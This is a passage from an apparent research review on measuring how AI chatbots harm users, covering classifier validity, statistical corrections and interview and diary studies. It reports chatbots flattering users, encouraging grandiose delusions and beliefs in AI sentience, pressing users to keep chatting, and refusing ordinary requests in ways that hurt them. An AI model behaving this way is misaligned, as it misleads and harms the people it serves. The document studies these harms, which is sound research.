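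The instructions also tell the classifier not to treat frequent use or long conversations as evidence of dependency. This is sensible because many people use Claude all day for work, and relying on explicit statements probably makes the ratings more consistent. But the scale therefore measures how people talk about needing the AI. A student who jokes about being addicted to Claude could be rated higher than someone who no longer makes any decision without it but never says so.

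The instructions also don't clearly separate dependency from vulnerability. Their four examples of someone with no dependency, which include a contented introvert and a person who has managed diabetes for 15 years, also appear in the instructions for rating vulnerability. The examples show people who are coping well, but someone can cope well and still be unable to manage without the AI. For example, a stable, successful manager could be unable to send an email without asking Claude first.

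Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems raises the same difficulties as measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences. They distinguish the broad idea, the explicit definition, the instrument that applies it and the resulting numbers, and say that machine learning researchers often skip the definition. Sharma and colleagues did better by publishing their definitions, which lets outsiders find faults in them.

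Wallach and colleagues consider agreement with labelled data a very narrow test of validity, and they describe several others. One is whether a measure agrees with an established measure of the same thing, such as a questionnaire on dependency. Another is whether it can be told apart from measures of other things, such as heavy use. The dependency measure in the Claude study may not pass this second test. The study defines dependency by distress, not frequency of use, but frequent consultation appeared in almost all the summaries of conversations flagged for dependency, and distress about losing access appeared in fewer.

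If the dependency rating is valid, it should also predict something outside the transcript. For example, people with high ratings should cope worse than other users during an outage. Wallach and colleagues would also consider the consequences of using the measure. If a company trained its model to lower the dependency rate, the model might discourage people from saying they need it, without making them need it less.

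### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Researchers who label text with a language model must choose the model, the prompt wording and many settings, and different reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

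The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and it was no lower for tasks on which human raters agreed with each other. By deliberately choosing among these models and a few paraphrased prompts, the researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

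Models have improved much since then, and Baumann and colleagues found that better models made fewer of these errors. But a model's labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that they could explain, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. The best predictor of risk was how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance, and large differences carried much less risk than small ones.

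If a classifier makes errors at the same rate in two groups, the observed difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If the classifier does better than chance, this shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. In the findings about Claude, the gap between relationship conversations, at about 8%, and software development, at under 1%, is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone. It would be misleading only if the classifier raised false alarms much more often in relationship conversations.

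The rise in disempowerment potential over 2025 is less certain, even though the researchers used the same classifiers throughout. The classifiers' instructions list words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" as signs of unwarranted confidence. If newer versions of Claude used such words more often, the classifiers might rate their responses more severely even if the claims were no less accurate. Human ratings of a random sample from each month would show whether the classifiers' errors had changed.

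### Correcting a rate with human labels

The formula at the start of this section needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler correction that doesn't require these estimates. Researchers run the classifier on everything, have people label a small random sample, and use the sample to measure how far off the classifier's rate is.

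Suppose a classifier flags 3% of 100,000 conversations. People read a random sample of 1,000 and flag 24, while the classifier flags 32 of the same 1,000. The classifier's rate in the sample is 0.8 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for all 100,000 is 3% − 0.8% = 2.2%. If 23 of the conversations were flagged by both, the margin of error is about 0.6 points. Using the human labels alone would give 2.4%, with a margin of about 0.95 points.

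The correction works however biased the classifier is, but a poor classifier widens the margin of error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with the same human labels, prediction-powered inference gave more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

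*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends the idea to later analyses, such as whether one group has a higher rate than another. The method, called design-based supervised learning, gave estimates with little bias across 18 labelling tasks.

These methods struggle with very rare cases. A random sample of 1,000 Claude conversations might well contain none rated severe for reality distortion potential. Pinterest samples risky-looking content more often, which increased the share of violations in its samples by 6 to 11 times, and then gives each of those items less weight in the estimate. Anthropic could similarly have people read several hundred of the 1,140 flagged conversations to see how many were false alarms.

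Finding the cases that Opus missed is harder. If people read 1,000 of the roughly 1.5 million unflagged conversations, each would represent about 1,500. A single missed case in that sample would more than double the estimated rate, and even if readers found none, Opus could still have missed thousands. Reading more of the conversations that Opus rated moderate would help, because missed severe cases are probably concentrated there.

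Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone avoided false positives better than using 100,000 uncorrected machine labels. Even with 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

These methods all require people to read a random sample of conversations, which is easy for Pinterest but not for a company that has promised its users privacy. Sharma and colleagues used feedback data for their checks, but Dobi and colleagues warn that samples chosen for convenience can misstate a classifier's error rates. Asking a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations would help, although people in the most trouble might be the least likely to agree.

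*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* points out that the corrected rate is also only as accurate as the human labels. At best, it estimates how many conversations people would have flagged if they had read them all.

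## Which harms leave no mark in a conversation?

Someone who read every conversation with Claude and labelled each one perfectly would still not know what happened to most of the users. Ruth's chat ends with a drafted message, and the break-up happens outside the chat. A reader of transcripts can miss seven kinds of harm, and better record-keeping would help with only some of them.

Because of this problem, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They counted disempowerment as actualized only where users showed signs of it in the conversation. For actions, the sign was usually regret or resentment, and for beliefs, it was usually that the user had acted on something false. By this measure, the rate of actualized reality distortion was 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and the rate of actualized action distortion was 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%).

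Those rates amount to about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, but only one in fifty of those with the same level of action distortion potential. A user can adopt a belief during the chat and say so, for example with "you've opened my eyes". But to report regretting a message, she has to send it, see how it goes and then return to the same conversation. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that users resist bad advice about actions better than false beliefs. The researchers think their rates are probably lower bounds because the method misses cases. It does miss cases, but false alarms could inflate the rates.

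### Consequences after the chat ends

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking a medicine that makes him drowsy. He gets a plausible answer and closes the app. The transcript shows the advice but not whether he followed it or became ill.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes, then asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. Among those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had. But 59.5% of a comparison group who had talked about their hobbies said the same, so "following advice" must include some very minor things.

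The conversations looked safe. A classifier screened each reply before participants saw it, and the researchers' review of the flagged replies found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages. At the follow-up, the people who had received personal advice were doing no better or worse than the hobby group, so on average no harm was missing from the transcripts. However, the researchers deliberately studied one structured conversation in the general population rather than heavy use or use in a crisis, and an average can hide a few people for whom the advice went badly wrong.

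### Feelings never typed

Ruth might type "perfect, thank you" while feeling sick about what she is going to do. Someone who asks for polite ways to decline every invitation this month might be busy or unable to face anyone.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected some of what transcripts leave out by having users record their unspoken reactions to the chatbot's replies and their reasons for sending their own messages. It argues that messages contain only a fraction of what people are thinking, partly because people save effort and partly because they write what seems socially appropriate.

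A classifier might still infer an unstated feeling from what a user writes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to estimate people's scores on psychological questionnaires from their writing as weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. It also warns that someone who never mentions a state of mind may still be in it. A low rate of expressed distress could therefore mean that users are well or that they keep their distress to themselves.

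### Harm the user does not recognise

A chatbot might help convince a woman that her brother is stealing from their mother when he isn't. If she then stops speaking to him and thanks the chatbot for its honesty, a search for complaints will miss the harm.

This is one reason Sharma and colleagues don't treat their zero for actualized value judgment distortion as evidence that it never happened. Their method depends on users showing in the same conversation that they recognise the harm. Users may feel regret without telling the AI, or may not realise for years that their judgments had stopped being their own, as can happen in a controlling relationship. The classifier evidently did flag some cases in the separate feedback data, since the researchers report how users rated them.

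Users' ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and so did conversations with actualized reality distortion. Conversations with actualized value judgment or action distortion got a much lower share, which is unsurprising because the classifier often identified those two kinds by the user's regret. A company that looked for harm in its thumbs-down ratings would find users who regretted sending a message, but would tend to miss users who had adopted a delusion and were pleased with it.

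The ratings are limited evidence of what users prefer. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who had a bad experience may also have rated the conversation before they realized it was bad.

A transcript can still expose some harms that the user would deny. If Claude tells someone that a dead relative is sending messages, a reader can see the problem even if the user is grateful. But a reader can't tell whether Claude is wrong to call Daniel abusive without knowing how Daniel behaves.

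### Change that builds up

A person who brings every quarrel to a chatbot for three months may come to find her friends slow and unsympathetic. Each chat might be kind and free of false statements. If she uses ChatGPT at home, Claude at work and a companion app at night, each company sees only part of the pattern.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested for this kind of change over three weeks with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o and remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. People with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse to help someone. The researchers chose dilemmas in which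 uncritical approval could do damage.

A company that asked people how each chat had gone would have been reassured. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, found them more helpful and felt more understood. But other survey questions told a different story:

| | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions (7-point scale) | 5.51 against 5.70 |
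| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice (7-point scale) | 0.37 points smaller |
| How much better other people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

The effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not one of the study's main outcomes. But a small average effect matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and this one was not limited to people with weak social ties, whom a company might otherwise single out for protection.

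The experiment gives stronger evidence that repeated use has a lasting effect than that the effect keeps growing. The difference in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the AI rose over time. The effects of repeated use over a year are unknown.

The effect may not depend on flattery either. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to an AI for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal conversations, and went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned to other subjects. Whether the increase is harmful depends on whom they would otherwise have talked to and what those people would have said.

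Users may also not notice such a change as it happens. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, quote someone who had drifted into using a chatbot for emotional support: "I don't think I actually realized it was happening".

### What the use replaced

Two men who each talk to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening could have identical transcripts, even if one has just moved to a city where he knows nobody and the other has stopped going to the choir he used to sing in.

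People sometimes mention their other sources of support in a conversation. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere. The other 78% may also have sought it without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

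Sharma and colleagues sorted their classifier's summaries by what they revealed about users' other support. Among conversations with moderate or severe dependency, most users had some human support but with gaps, and about a quarter had none they could use. This doesn't show whether the support broke down before or after they began to rely on Claude. For most of the 18 people in Vecchione and colleagues' study, the chatbot filled gaps that therapists and friends had left, without replacing anyone.

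In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that chatbots displace human company. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. This fits the displacement theory, but only the second survey asked about time with other people, so the study can't show that anyone's social life had shrunk. People with little company may instead use chatbots more.

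### Harm to people outside the conversation

Daniel never used the chatbot, so he cannot rate the conversation or correct Ruth's description of the three arguments. He may not know that a chatbot wrote the message that ended his relationship.

People like him are common in these conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality were most often about what someone else thought or felt. Those with the potential to distort value judgments were most often about the character of people in the user's life. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. One common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, which Anthropic notes can create or worsen divisions.

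How often this happens is less clear. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Earlier experiments found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, so Daniel might be harmed even if Ruth thinks no worse of him.

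Transcripts capture some of the chatbot's part in harming others. Akpinar and colleagues built classifiers for eight behaviours, one of which is helping a user to monitor someone or access their private information without permission. A flag shows that the chatbot helped, but not whether the user went ahead or how the person being watched was affected. Other losses involve no misconduct. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends their evenings with a chatbot, their partner and friends lose company too.

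### People who have stopped using the system

Ruth might delete the app on the day Daniel moves out. From then on, she is missing from the company's statistics altogether.

A product can look safer than it is when the people it harms stop using it. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have a flagged conversation each month, and 10 of those 20 leave because it has made their lives worse. If nothing else changes, the company will count 10 affected users out of 990 the next month, and the rate will fall from 2% to about 1% although nobody has been helped.

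Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through a survey platform rather than through Character.AI, which let them include people who had stopped using Character.AI. Of the 439 people they reached again, 108 had stopped. Lighter users were more likely to have stopped, which suggests that most people who leave are not heavy users. But 743 of the original 1,182 participants never responded again, mostly because they had left the survey platform, and heavier users were less likely to return.

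### What better logs could recover

Companies could keep better records by linking each user's conversations over time and asking users what happened next.

Linking a user's logs would help most with detecting gradual change. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text may be similar, but the second pattern may point to a more serious problem. Linked logs would also show that a user had expressed regret in a new chat or had stopped using the product, though not why they stopped.

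Follow-up questions would recover more. Anthropic already runs an interview tool in the consumer versions of Claude, and its study of personal guidance proposes using the tool to contact people after they receive advice. If asked two weeks later how things had gone with Daniel, the user could mention the break-up in one sentence. But that answer would be a personal account, which the original transcript lacks, even if the company stored the two together.

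The timing of the question also matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared mood ratings from just before and just after each conversation and found a lift, but it found no lasting benefit. A company that asked users only as the chat closed would have recorded only the lift in mood.

| | Linked conversations | Follow-up question in the product | Interview with the user |
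|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences after the chat | If the user returns and mentions them | Yes, as the user tells it | Yes, as the user tells it |
| Feelings never typed | No | Briefly | Yes, if the user remembers and is willing |
| Harm the user does not recognise | Only if the text itself gives it away | No | Rarely |
| Change that builds up | Mostly, within one product | If the company repeats the question | Across products, if the user has noticed it |
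| What the use replaced | Only if the user mentions it | Whom the user might have asked | What the user gave up, but not how it would have gone |
| Harm to third parties | Only the user's side | Only the user's side | Only the user's side |
| People who have stopped | That they left, but not why | No | Yes, if the interviewer can find them |

Better logs could therefore close much of the gap around change that builds up and narrow the gap around consequences after the chat. No transcript can close the other five gaps, however long a company keeps it, because the missing facts were never in a conversation.

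An interview with the user fills some of those five gaps but not all. Ruth can describe the dread she didn't type and explain why she deleted the app. If she wrongly believes that Daniel abused her, she will repeat that to the interviewer. She can say that she would otherwise have phoned her sister, but not whether her sister's advice would have saved the relationship. Researchers need a comparison group to estimate what chatbot use replaces. They also need one to detect an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, which no single participant could have noticed. Some people who have stopped using a chatbot are too ill to be interviewed, or have died, so researchers must rely on relatives and records. To learn about harm to third parties such as Daniel, an interviewer would have to talk to them.

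## What have interviews and diaries found?

Interviews and diaries are most useful for learning how a harm developed, including the parts that happened away from the chatbot. The studies so far are small, and most recruited people who already had a relevant experience. But they have found things that a company reading transcripts would probably miss, such as relatives' warnings that users ignored and chatbot refusals that made users feel worse.

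### From recruitment to themes

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a list of topics but follows up on what the person says. If Ruth said she "just knew" the chatbot was right about Daniel, the interviewer could ask when she had started to feel sure, whereas on a questionnaire she would go on to the next item.

Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, studied how people with depression judge a chatbot's help in managing it. With ethics approval, they recruited 17 adults in the United States through a national registry of health research volunteers. All had a clinician's diagnosis of major depression and had used a chatbot more than once. The researchers interviewed each person in a single video call of 35 to 80 minutes. They paid participants $25 near the start of the call, however long it lasted, so that nobody had a financial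 reason to continue if they felt uncomfortable.

The interviewer asked each participant about their diagnosis, treatment and support, then watched their screen while they tried Zenny, a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants worked through two to four invented situations, such as telling a friend about their depression, and answered questions as they went. The researchers used invented situations to avoid asking directly about people's worst experiences. One participant still became distressed, and the interviewer paused to make sure they were comfortable continuing.

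Software transcribed the recordings, and the first author corrected the transcripts against the audio. Two researchers read all the material several times, including the interviewers' notes and the chats with Zenny. The first author then coded it, labelling each passage by topic, starting with broad labels (benefits, limitations, concerns) and developing them into three themes after discussion with the team. The first theme was whether the advice was accurate and usable, and the second was how far a chatbot's comfort could replace a person's. The third was that people wanted more personal advice but held back the personal information it would require. A classifier would struggle to find this third theme because people left that information out of the chat.

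One person did most of the coding. The paper discloses that this person has lived with chronic mental health conditions and volunteers for an advocacy group, so that readers can take this into account. Participants judged the chatbot during an hour of mostly invented problems, and they might judge it differently after months of using it for real ones.

### Inside a delusional spiral

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford University, interviewed people who had lost touch with shared reality during long, intense use of a chatbot. They found participants in an online community for people who have been through such a spiral, and spoke to each for 60 to 90 minutes. They began in November 2025 and had 15 participants by 8 April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

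The participants often started by using the chatbot for practical tasks, such as work or finishing a creative project. One described using it "as a resource tool" before this turned into "emotional venting". Many then began to develop a project or a grand theory with it, on subjects including quantum physics, cryptography, metaphysics and conspiracy theories. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some participants came to treat it as an authority on these subjects. The study's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes a participant who said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". It also quotes a description of the chatbot playing on a desire for "discovery and visibility and validation".

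Several participants came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, alive or an "emergent consciousness", and some formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for. One said their project was "basically about bringing forth sentience". The poster also quotes someone who felt that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and that they had a job to do.

Some participants acted on what they had come to believe by publicising work they had done with the chatbot, contacting outsiders about it or trying to patent it. Participants also lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered.

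Family members and others around the participants had raised concerns, which the participants rejected. A company would seldom learn this from a transcript, because a warning given in person appears there only if the user tells the chatbot about it. Safety advice that teaches relatives to recognise a spiral may not help much if the user already trusts the chatbot over them by the time they notice.

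Some participants kept using chatbots after their spirals ended. "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them", one participant said. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

The accounts from the Human Line Project, which Morrin and colleagues analysed, describe similar beliefs. Of the 102 reports with delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious and 16 involved a supposed scientific discovery. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 and beliefs about persecution in 35. Both studies relied on communities for people with these experiences and may include some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate samples would give. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found encouragement of users' grandeur and misconceptions about AI sentience in the logs themselves, so the themes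 are not just products of memory.

Yang and colleagues' participants had also recovered enough to describe what happened as a spiral. Someone who still believes in the discovery has no reason to join a community for people who were deceived. The interviews are therefore better evidence about spirals that people recognised afterwards than about ongoing ones.

### The same reply, different harms

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) asked for written accounts to find a wider range of harms. Between July and September 2024, they surveyed 283 adults who had both lived with mental health problems and had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. Each could describe up to three such experiences. The researchers kept 290 descriptions from 279 people, and about 70% of the descriptions concerned ChatGPT.

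Two researchers labelled about a quarter of the responses to draft a set of categories. Four researchers then refined the categories, and the whole team discussed them until it agreed. The researchers also held three workshops with seven members of a mental health advisory board, who checked whether the categories made sense and suggested how chatbots could do better.

The resulting taxonomy lists 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of context. Some of the behaviours would probably be on any company's list, such as suggesting something harmful or agreeing with everything the user says. Others are less obvious, such as refusing to help, being relentlessly cheerful, or sounding like a machine when someone wants comfort. The impacts include distress, lost trust, social withdrawal and a sense of losing one's individuality. The context includes the person's history, state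 of mind, finances and reason for using the chatbot.

The researchers use four short stories, each combining details from several responses, to show how behaviour, context and impact fit together:

| | Context | What the chatbot did | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Restless but coping | Made a harmful suggestion (to express his anger directly) | Began to doubt its reliability |
| Leah | Vulnerable, with body image struggles | Made a harmful suggestion (to "regain discipline") | Physical harm |
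| Jane | History of addiction and depression | Refused to help | Loss of individuality |
| Raj | History of schizophrenia and depression | Persuaded him to doubt his sense of reality | Loss of individuality |

A classifier that rated only the chatbot's conduct might give John's and Leah's conversations the same score. Distinguishing them would require information about how Leah was feeling when she asked, which she might not have shared.

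A classifier that looks for harmful content would make a different kind of mistake with Jane's story, because it would treat a refusal as safe. One real participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety and said that the chatbot's refusal made it worse. Another asked how enslaved Black women had been treated. In a preprint of the paper, Chandra and colleagues report that the chatbot flagged the question as an abuse of the platform, and the participant felt that it had dismissed those women's history as unimportant. A company that reduced its rate of harmful replies by refusing more often could cause more of these experiences.

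In about half of the descriptions, people said the experience had interfered with daily life, but in only 6% did they say it had done so significantly. According to the preprint, the effects lasted for weeks or longer in 52% of cases. People felt the effects immediately in 83% of cases, but this doesn't mean that slow harms are rare, because the survey asked about the last time a chatbot had affected them badly. That question makes people more likely to recall one upsetting reply than a change that took months.

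The three lists allow 19 × 21 × 15 = 5,985 combinations of one behaviour, one impact and one context, and Chandra and colleagues say they did not observe them all. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist for imagining what could go wrong than for predicting the effects of a given behaviour. For example, a team testing a new model could use it to consider how a refusal would affect someone who had already been turned away elsewhere.

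### Turning to a chatbot in a crisis

All of those participants were required to have had a bad experience. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had no such requirement in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, and they heard about many benefits. They collected written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. They asked for writing because it is less likely than speech to make people relive a trauma, and because a survey is easier to leave than an interview. They also interviewed 16 mental health clinicians, advocates and researchers.

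Forty-two of the 53 people (79%) were satisfied with the chatbot. Afterwards, 60% did something known to help in a crisis: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that got them through until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

Many of the crises resembled Ruth's. About 40% began with trouble in a relationship or the loss of someone close, and the person involved was often someone the user would otherwise have relied on. One user who was having problems with their boyfriend wrote, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend". Another discussed with ChatGPT whether to end a friendship, decided to end it, and had ChatGPT help write the message.

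None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated recommendations frustrating and went to sleep. A company that counted helpline referrals as successes would rate that conversation very highly. The finding may not apply to everyone in a crisis, because people who are comfortable calling a helpline may do that instead of opening a chatbot. But it gives companies a good reason to find out what happens after a referral.

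The benefits call for similar caution in interpretation. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, so they were likely to reach people who were already looking for help. Some who phoned a therapist would have done so without the chatbot. Since the researchers did not ask for chat logs, nobody can check whether the replies people found comforting were also good advice.

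### How diary studies work

The accounts so far all depend on memory, sometimes of events many months earlier. A diary study reduces this problem by asking people to record events or feelings repeatedly, close to when they happen. Researchers have to decide what should prompt an entry. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* distinguishes diaries that people fill in at fixed intervals, usually daily, from reports after a particular event and from experience sampling, in which a device signals at random times. Each would give a different picture of Ruth's week:

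| When Ruth writes | What she would probably record | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every evening | Sending the message, and the days after Daniel left | A feeling that had faded by the evening |
| After each chat | Her relief or dread about the message | Daniel moving out, if she did not open the chatbot again |
| At random times | Her mood on an ordinary afternoon | The chat, unless a signal came soon afterwards |

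*Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of trust in chatbots that people use for emotional support, asked participants for a diary entry after each such conversation. The form had 12 questions, and participants could attach the transcript. Completing it every time would be a burden for frequent users. The researchers required only three entries in two weeks and sent a reminder every two to four days. They then held 24 interviews, in which they could ask about anything unclear in the entries.

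*More than Decision Support* (2026) shows how unevenly people keep a diary. Over four weeks, 25 patients who used chatbots for health questions made 587 entries about their conversations, but one person made only eight and another 28. The researchers paid $1.50 for each entry about a conversation and nothing for an entry that reported no conversation that day. Paying per entry encourages people to keep writing, but here it also gave them a small reason to consult the chatbot more often, which is a drawback in a study of how often and why people do so.

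Participants have less work to do when they can choose what to record. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, people used the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each and saved screenshots and short notes at emotionally significant moments. This works well for recording a reply that hurts or comforts someone, but less well for a gradual change in which no single moment seems worth noting.

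Drop-out distorts the findings most when people leave because of what the researchers are studying. Someone who stays up all night with a chatbot may stop filling in forms about it, so the diary would have fewer entries as the problem got worse. Keeping a diary can also change what people do. If Ruth had to write down each evening why she had asked a chatbot about Daniel, she might begin to wonder about it and phone her sister instead. That might be good for Ruth, but the researchers would underestimate how much people like her rely on chatbots.

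*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, used what it calls a retrospective diary. After the interview, participants could spend a week writing about important moments from any point in the relationship. The researchers did not ask for daily entries because those moments might have happened long before the study. This method can cover a first declaration of love from a year ago, but it loses the main advantage of a diary, which is that people record events before they have time to forget or reinterpret them.

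### Six months of emotional support

Vecchione and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute Data & Society, ran a six-month study of 18 adults in the United States who already used a chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. They recruited participants through flyers, a TikTok video and community networks, and interviewed all 18 at the start. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a second interview at the end. In the diaries, participants recorded which chatbot they had used, why, and what happened, and they could add transcripts.

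Most participants first used a chatbot for tasks such as schoolwork or planning, then drifted into talking about their relationships and distress. Few noticed this at the time, and noticing rarely led people to stop. One participant realised it was happening only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

Some participants had trouble ending conversations. The chatbots tended to end each reply with another question, and one participant had told theirs to "shut up". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it still replied, saying it wouldn't bother them. Vecchione and colleagues see this as a way of retaining users, and several participants thought so too. But users can only guess at a company's motives, and the researchers note that some such habits may emerge from training without anyone choosing them. Transcripts would better show how often this happens, since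 a company could count the replies that try to continue a conversation after the user has said goodbye.

Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. Some were continuous, while others went on in the background as the person cooked or worked a shift. A company's logs could show that a session lasted four hours, but probably not that the user was at work the whole time. One man who regularly talked to a chatbot for hours said he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut down, and that it felt like an addiction.

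The same man had created a romantic companion on ChatGPT. He knew she was not real, but his body responded to her anyway. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind her, he felt the company had "lobotomized" her. She now declined to discuss things they had talked about freely. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got only "a xerox of a Xerox". A classifier comparing the two models might rate the new one's refusals as an improvement, and in some respects they may have been, but it would not detect that he felt he had lost someone. The paper includes no other first-hand account of a model change, so it doesn't show how often people react this way.

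Participants also disliked flattery, which they called "glazing", and many had written instructions telling the chatbot to avoid it. One still said that the chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse" during a period of distress, and that talking to a human therapist had resolved the problem.

Most of them understood such risks and carried on. One could not afford $200 for a therapy session. Another expected companies to use her data whatever she did, and said "let me use it for my advantage". A third wished she had a person to talk to instead of a bot. A company that looked only at how often these people came back might conclude that they were happy with the product. Warnings about dependence or privacy would tell these users little they didn't already know, and Vecchione and colleagues argue that they lacked alternatives.

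The paper attributes only the session lengths to the diaries, so it is unclear how much they added to the interviews. The complaints about flattery came from interviews and focus groups, and the paper does not specify which stage of the study produced most of the other quotations. The diaries cannot have captured the beginning of the drift, because every participant was already using a chatbot for support when the study started. The researchers chose existing users to avoid encouraging anyone to take up a potentially harmful habit. A less risky way to observe drift would be to give diaries to people who had recently started using a chatbot for work, though most of them might never confide in it.

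Vecchione and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may be unusually reflective about their chatbot use, and that keeping diaries may have made them more so. They also screened out people in acute distress, so the study covers milder cases. They began with the view that current AI governance is inadequate, and they ask readers to take this into account. That seems particularly important for their conclusion that dependency is a predictable result of designing chatbots for engagement. Participants' accounts make this conclusion plausible, but the study included no one whose chatbot was designed differently, and such users might have become just as dependent.

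### Mood after each conversation

Random prompts would help with some of these questions, because they reach people when they are not thinking about the chatbot. Studies that use them with ordinary chatbot users appear to be rare. The nearest recent equivalent is an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. It assigned 296 students in their first term at university to text every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text every day with another first-year student chosen at random, or write a brief journal entry. The experiment lasted two weeks.

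The students who texted Sam were in a less negative mood immediately afterwards, much like those who texted a fellow student, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. But after two weeks they were no less lonely than at the start and just as lonely as the journal group, while the students who texted a human had become less lonely. A diary that recorded only mood after each conversation would have made Sam look about as good as a person.

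Unlike the diary studies above, this experiment included a group without a chatbot. If the researchers had followed only the students who texted Sam, they would have found no change in loneliness. They could not have known whether Sam had failed to help or had kept a hard first term from making the students lonelier. The journal group suggests that Sam had failed to help.

### Prevalence and cause

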